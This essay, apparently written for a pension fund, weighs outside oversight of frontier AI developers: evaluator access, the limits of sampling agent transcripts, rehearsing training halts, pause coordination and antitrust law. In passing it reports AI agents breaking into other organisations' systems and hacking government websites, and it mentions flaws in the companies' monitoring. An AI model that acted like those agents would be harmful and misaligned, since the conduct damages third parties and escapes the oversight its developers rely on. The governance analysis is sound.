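In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

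The bank comparison is less damaging once company size is taken into account. In 2012 the Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, which had around 260,000 employees, or 4,000 per examiner. Six people would match that ratio at a company with 24,000 employees, and Anthropic is probably much smaller. But AI agents now do a lot of Anthropic's work, so counting employees understates how much there is to examine. The 65 examiners also did not prevent JPMorgan from losing about $6 billion on derivatives that year.

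Krell is clearly right about volume. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, it searched about 481 million transcripts. If six people each read 100 transcripts a day for 250 working days, they would get through 150,000, or about 0.03%. Random sampling would help them estimate how common a problem is, but not rule out a rare one. If people read *n* transcripts chosen at random and find no incident, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly:

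3 / *n*

With 150,000 transcripts, the limit is 0.002%, so there could still be about 9,600 incidents among the 481 million. To find rare events, evaluators have to search with AI and accept its errors.

Independent evaluators can still improve the company's own searches. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth break-in, and Anthropic then widened its search to the 481 million transcripts. METR's involvement helped without METR having to read them all, because Anthropic had to organize its records for an outsider.

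Team size also matters less for some jobs than for others. A small team could quite easily establish whether a committee met before a training run and whether anyone's objection changed the decision, but it would find it much harder to show that a model has no hidden goals. Krell calls the arrangement a pilot and says the test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Anthropic could commit to that now, perhaps by tying the size of the team to the computing power it uses for research.

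The other main complaint is that the companies have given less access than they promised. This applies more to OpenAI, but METR cannot see everything at Anthropic either. The companies reply that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. That worry is reasonable because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and had two security incidents in 2026. In one, a key for using public models was stolen, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. Supervised devices and limits on copying would deal with much of the risk.

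### Evaluating a plan for systems that do not exist

An evaluator can test a company's argument about a model before the model exists, and METR has done so at least once. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that its assessment of sabotage risk also applied to future models within a specified scope, and METR (2025) reviewed that argument. Evaluators could review long-term plans in a similar way. The company would state the conditions under which its argument holds, for instance that models cannot complete certain tasks without writing out their reasoning. The evaluator would judge whether these are the right conditions and announce when a new model no longer meets them.

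Evaluators can also judge whether a forecast has come true. METR did this for automated research in its November review, and was more inclined than Anthropic to conclude that the models had crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had promised to stop training at that threshold, the review would now make it harder for the company to decide quietly that the threshold was further away.

A developer can rehearse some parts of its plan. For example, it could tell its staff that the safety tests on the current training run have become inconclusive, and let an evaluator watch what happens. The evaluator would see how long it took to reach the person in charge, whether staff halted the run, and whether anyone restarted it without permission. Halting a run for a few hours would be a small loss compared with discovering during a real emergency that nobody knew how to do it.

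Evaluators are much less reliable when they predict whether the research meant to control later systems will succeed. People at METR did not foresee how much AI would speed up research at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked with METR on the Hugging Face inquiry, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The fund should give much less weight to an evaluator's judgment that a plan for superintelligence is adequate than to a statement that the company had successfully rehearsed a stop.

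So far, developers have given evaluators few long-term plans to examine. The chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report is more than 60 pages long, but its "Looking forward" section is only about one page. METR might learn more through its new access, because its remit includes the company's practices as well as its models. The fund could ask Anthropic to have METR check whether the company has decided what must happen before a halted training run can restart. METR could publish a yes or no answer without revealing the plan.

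## Whether cooperation changes what developers do

A pension fund that asks Anthropic to let METR check the company's plan for restarting training assumes that polite requests work. Some people who worry about the same risks think they probably don't. In the autumn of 2026, several of these people resigned from AI developers, urged others to leave, or told the public not to trust Anthropic at all.

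The case for cooperation depends on four premises: developers share outsiders' concern about losing control of AI, developers will say more in confidence than in public, outsiders have something developers need, and conversations can change developers' decisions. A fund with enough to offer could still bargain with a developer that did not share its concern, but the fund would gain nothing if conversations never changed decisions.

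### Do developers share the concern?

Many people who work for AI developers take the risks seriously. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, puts the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that his former colleagues there understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune. He said that staff at OpenAI, where he had also worked, had not deeply absorbed what was at stake.

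Coxon's complaint shows why shared concern may not lead to caution. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, and that rival companies are more careless, has a reason to develop it faster. The fund could therefore use its meeting to ask Anthropic's managers what evidence would convince them that staying ahead no longer makes the world safer. It would waste the meeting by trying to persuade them that AI is dangerous.

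### Will they say more in private?

Outsiders who cooperate with developers usually see more than the public does. OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face incident far more transcripts than it gave the public, and Anthropic showed METR examples that it later redacted. But a company's private statements can also be less cautious than its public ones. The draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with congressional offices in the autumn was weaker than the principles Amodei published in November.

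Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute makes a broader accusation in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). He says Anthropic's leaders warn the public about self-improving AI while boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Anthropic had already made this pitch publicly in its prospectus, published three weeks earlier. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describes the prospectus's "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.

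The fund also usually cannot check private answers or repeat them to its savers. The best argument for confidential meetings is that they can be a step towards publication, because the fund can use them to find out which answers the company could publish and why it is reluctant to publish the others.

### What outsiders can offer

Money is the least persuasive thing a pension fund can offer a developer that already holds more than $100 billion. Expertise is more persuasive, at least from evaluators, who have found flaws in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems that the companies' own staff had missed.

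A large, cautious investor can also lend a developer credibility. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, thinks the companies' calls for caution seem meant to win over investors before they go public, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. If he is right, such an investor's approval has some value to them. Critics worry that investors give it too easily. A fund might have one pleasant meeting and then write in its annual report that it has a "constructive dialogue" with Anthropic, which readers could mistake for an endorsement. The fund can avoid this by also reporting which questions the company has not answered.

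Developers say they also need protection from competition law, which may stop them from agreeing to slow down together. This protection can come from governments but not from investors.

### Can a conversation change a decision?

Competition is the best reason to doubt that cooperation changes what developers do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI lab to pause training its largest models for six months. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) recalls that tens of thousands of people signed the letter but no lab paused. He thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. A good argument from an investor, such as a pension fund, would not have given them that confidence.

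However, many decisions that matter for long-term safety barely affect a developer's position in the race. A developer can name the person who can halt a training run, and publish the conditions for restarting one, without slowing the run down. Dialogue should therefore work better on governance and disclosure than on pace. Pace is not completely fixed either, since Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January.

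### The case against talking

Opponents of dialogue think it can do harm. A company looks more trustworthy when its critics meet it, and critics who are busy advising it may stop campaigning. The company can also point to voluntary arrangements when legislators propose binding rules.

The most prominent attack of this kind came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They write that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They also accuse it of quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

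The signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, as well as Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories all recognise the danger of a company that convinces itself "its own dominance is the greater good". The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

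Much of the criticism is accurate. Anthropic presents self-improvement as central to its business, and in February it dropped its promise to pause alone, though it announced the change and gave reasons. The accusation about lobbying is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, while Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. Both could be true, because Anthropic also sought changes to an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

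Anthropic did not immediately reply to The National's questions about the statement, but Amodei had already answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei argued that a developer can raise industry standards far more effectively from the frontier. He listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money and admitted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes.

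The statement does not seem to have deterred many investors, since Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion. It also made no request that Anthropic could meet. The signatories want people to "reject" what they see as an attempt to amass power, and they are so divided about AI that they would struggle to agree on anything more specific. The pension fund asked narrower questions, which the company can at least act on.

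### Resignations and the call to leave

When Coxon resigned on 8 September, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and called for a pause. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its testing and its scaling policy. Anthropic defended its record but did not answer Coxon's main point, which was about the race between AI developers.

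The companies used Coxon's post to highlight their own safety work, according to an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns and advised Coxon before Coxon resigned, thinks the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect this political will". In his view, a developer can adopt a critic's language without taking up what the critic demands.

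By early October David Robinson, who had led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism matters to investors because outsiders use those reports to judge the company's safety.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Former employees can speak more freely, and a company that keeps losing good researchers has a commercial reason to change. But those who stay can object before a decision, and outsiders rely on them for information. If all the cautious people left, the fund's questions would go to colleagues who cared less about the answers. Threatening to leave is probably more useful than a mass departure,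 but the threat works only if some people do leave.

The evidence that voluntary arrangements delay binding rules is mixed. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's testing institute, says the companies want to choose their own evaluators and are not asking for more government oversight. This is unfair to OpenAI, which has called for a stronger institute. New York and Illinois also passed laws during these conversations, although Illinois amended its audit rules to meet concerns from Anthropic and others. The White House accord fits the critics' account better. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

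### Promises to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research could accelerate AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. They did not ask their employers to stop anything, but John Schulman, who signed it, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

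Nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic, where they made up roughly a tenth of the staff. Almost a quarter of all early signatories stayed anonymous, so some employees may have thought it risky to support the request even though several chief scientists had signed it.

Amodei takes up the same problem in the second and third steps of his September essay, which depend on other companies and on governments. For talks with authoritarian states, he suggests starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps moving on to a "speed limit" on self-improvement, according to The Indian Express. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify. He also wants the United States to widen its lead over China, which gives American companies a reason to keep moving fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more hopeful about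 verification and point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites.

| Subject | What leaders have said or promised | What companies have done | What is still only talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI committed to them | METR has broad access at Anthropic; four evaluators have narrower terms at OpenAI | Similar access at Google, Meta and xAI |
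| Limits on pace | Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call; Hassabis supported its direction | OpenAI has discussed pausing with Anthropic and Google | Any agreed limit, or a way to measure one |
| Common standards | The six signatories of the White House accord promised to meet regularly | The companies have discussed safety | The standards themselves |
| Agreement with China | Amodei proposed narrow agreements first | He and others have argued for it in public | Negotiations on a speed limit |

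Altman said pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, which suggests that his support was more than politeness. But Anthropic's own commitment is limited. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the company will host evaluators even if no other developer does, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Its postponement of training is a modest exception to that condition.

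Whether talking can solve this depends on how much each developer would gain by racing ahead of a rival that had slowed down. Suppose two developers each value a joint slowdown at 4, a race at 2 and slowing down alone at 0. These numbers are invented. If racing ahead of a slower rival is worth 3, a developer that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* should do the same when:

4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

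This is true when *p* is at least two-thirds. Evaluators could then make a big difference, because a credible report that one company had slowed down would make the other more confident. But if racing ahead is worth 5, the right-hand side is always larger, and a developer should race however much it trusts its rival. Only an outside penalty or reward would change that. The developers' public statements fit a value of 3, but a company that valued racing ahead at 5 would have good reason to say the same things.

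### What competition law allows

American competition law bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering the justification, including many agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a formal pause could fall into this category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more effective, but they would also help prove that an agreement existed.

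The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. A developer that decides alone to pause, perhaps under public pressure, faces little risk. If each developer signed a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests triggered the pauses, the arrangement would be easier to defend than a direct agreement but would still be risky. The companies could not rely on a court to accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

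Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The request also seems to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

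The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably share information about dangerous behaviour or security flaws under existing law. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. The legality of an agreement on how fast to develop models is much more doubtful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the government's 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information does not necessarily settle questions of pace or release dates.

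Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Until Congress passes one, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal in advance. Its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, has said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". If a developer tells the pension fund that competition law prevents it from agreeing to slow down, the fund should ask whether it has requested a meeting.

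### What would show that dialogue worked

Evidence that the fund influenced a company could include a decision the company changed, a burden it accepted, or a commitment it kept when breaking it would have been easier. A friendly meeting is not evidence of influence. The fund would also need some reason to think the company would have acted differently without the conversation. A dated letter asking for the change would help, as would minutes showing that the board discussed it.

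OpenAI's pauses meet the first two conditions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face incident. The pause lasted two weeks, according to UNIAN's *OpenAI призупинила навчання новітніх ШІ-моделей через втрату контролю над ними*. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only after adding safeguards.

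The incidents are the obvious explanation for both pauses, and nothing suggests that an investor's question played a part. But shortly before the second pause, the outside evaluator Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. This may have influenced OpenAI's decision, though OpenAI might have paused anyway.

Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators had more mixed causes. Amodei attributes his September proposals to the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face incident. Coxon had also resigned four days before the essay appeared, many employees had signed the July statement, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. These pressures probably explain the timing better than dialogue does. Jasmine Sun, a writer interviewed by ChinaTalk, similarly thinks that a real incident changed public opinion after years of warnings about extinction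 had not. Years of work with METR may explain the form of the commitment, because Anthropic already knew an evaluator that could do the job. Anthropic also took a real risk, since METR can publish criticism without its approval.

Criticism of Anthropic's draft bill changed at least the company's stated position. After the draft leaked, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, publicly responded to the main objections. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* as saying that Anthropic planned to revise the section on overriding state laws so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators. Amodei's November principles left the states more room than the draft had. This is fairly good evidence that argument can influence a developer. But the argument happened in public, after a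 leak, and private conversations with congressional offices had produced the weaker version. Anthropic also has not yet had to give up a bill it wanted in order to keep to its new position.

Anthropic has kept some commitments under pressure. It is still fighting the White House in court over restrictions on military use of its models. It also had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. Amodei says the delay probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations compelled the company to act as it did in several of the cases Amodei lists. Even if they never did, the cases show that Anthropic will sometimes give up an advantage for the sake of caution, but not that outsiders persuaded it to.

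There is little public evidence that private dialogue has changed developers' largest decisions. This is partly because successful private conversations are seldom made public, so the record may understate their effect. Developers could correct this by publishing how many decisions they changed after an outsider objected, even without naming the outsider.

### Private talks with a public deadline

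In the most convincing successes, outsiders talked with the developer and also had some power over it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California won safety commitments from OpenAI because they could have opposed its restructuring. METR had less power over Anthropic when the two discussed access, but it could refuse to take part, and it had made its conditions public.

A threat can work even if it is not very likely to be carried out. Suppose answering a question would cost a developer $1 million in staff and legal time, and a public dispute with investors would cost it $50 million. The developer should answer if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of that dispute by more than 2 percentage points. But it must also believe that a proper answer will prevent the dispute. If it expects the investors to condemn it whatever it says, it has no reason to spend the $1 million.

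Outsiders can divide this work without coordinating closely. A campaign group can embarrass a company that stays silent about its safety plans, while an evaluator gives the company a credible way to respond. This stops working if the evaluator starts to depend on the company's goodwill, or if the company comes to see every private conversation as preparation for public criticism.

The pension fund can reduce that risk by telling the developer at the start what it will keep confidential and what it will publish. For example, it could promise never to repeat what the developer says in a meeting, but to publish its own questions after six months and mark those the developer has not answered publicly. It could add that it will vote against the directors responsible for safety if the question about restarting training is still unanswered at the next annual meeting. At Anthropic or Meta the vote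 would fail, so publication is the more serious threat. The fund needs to be ready to carry out both threats, because a developer that sees one deadline pass without consequences will take the next one less seriously.
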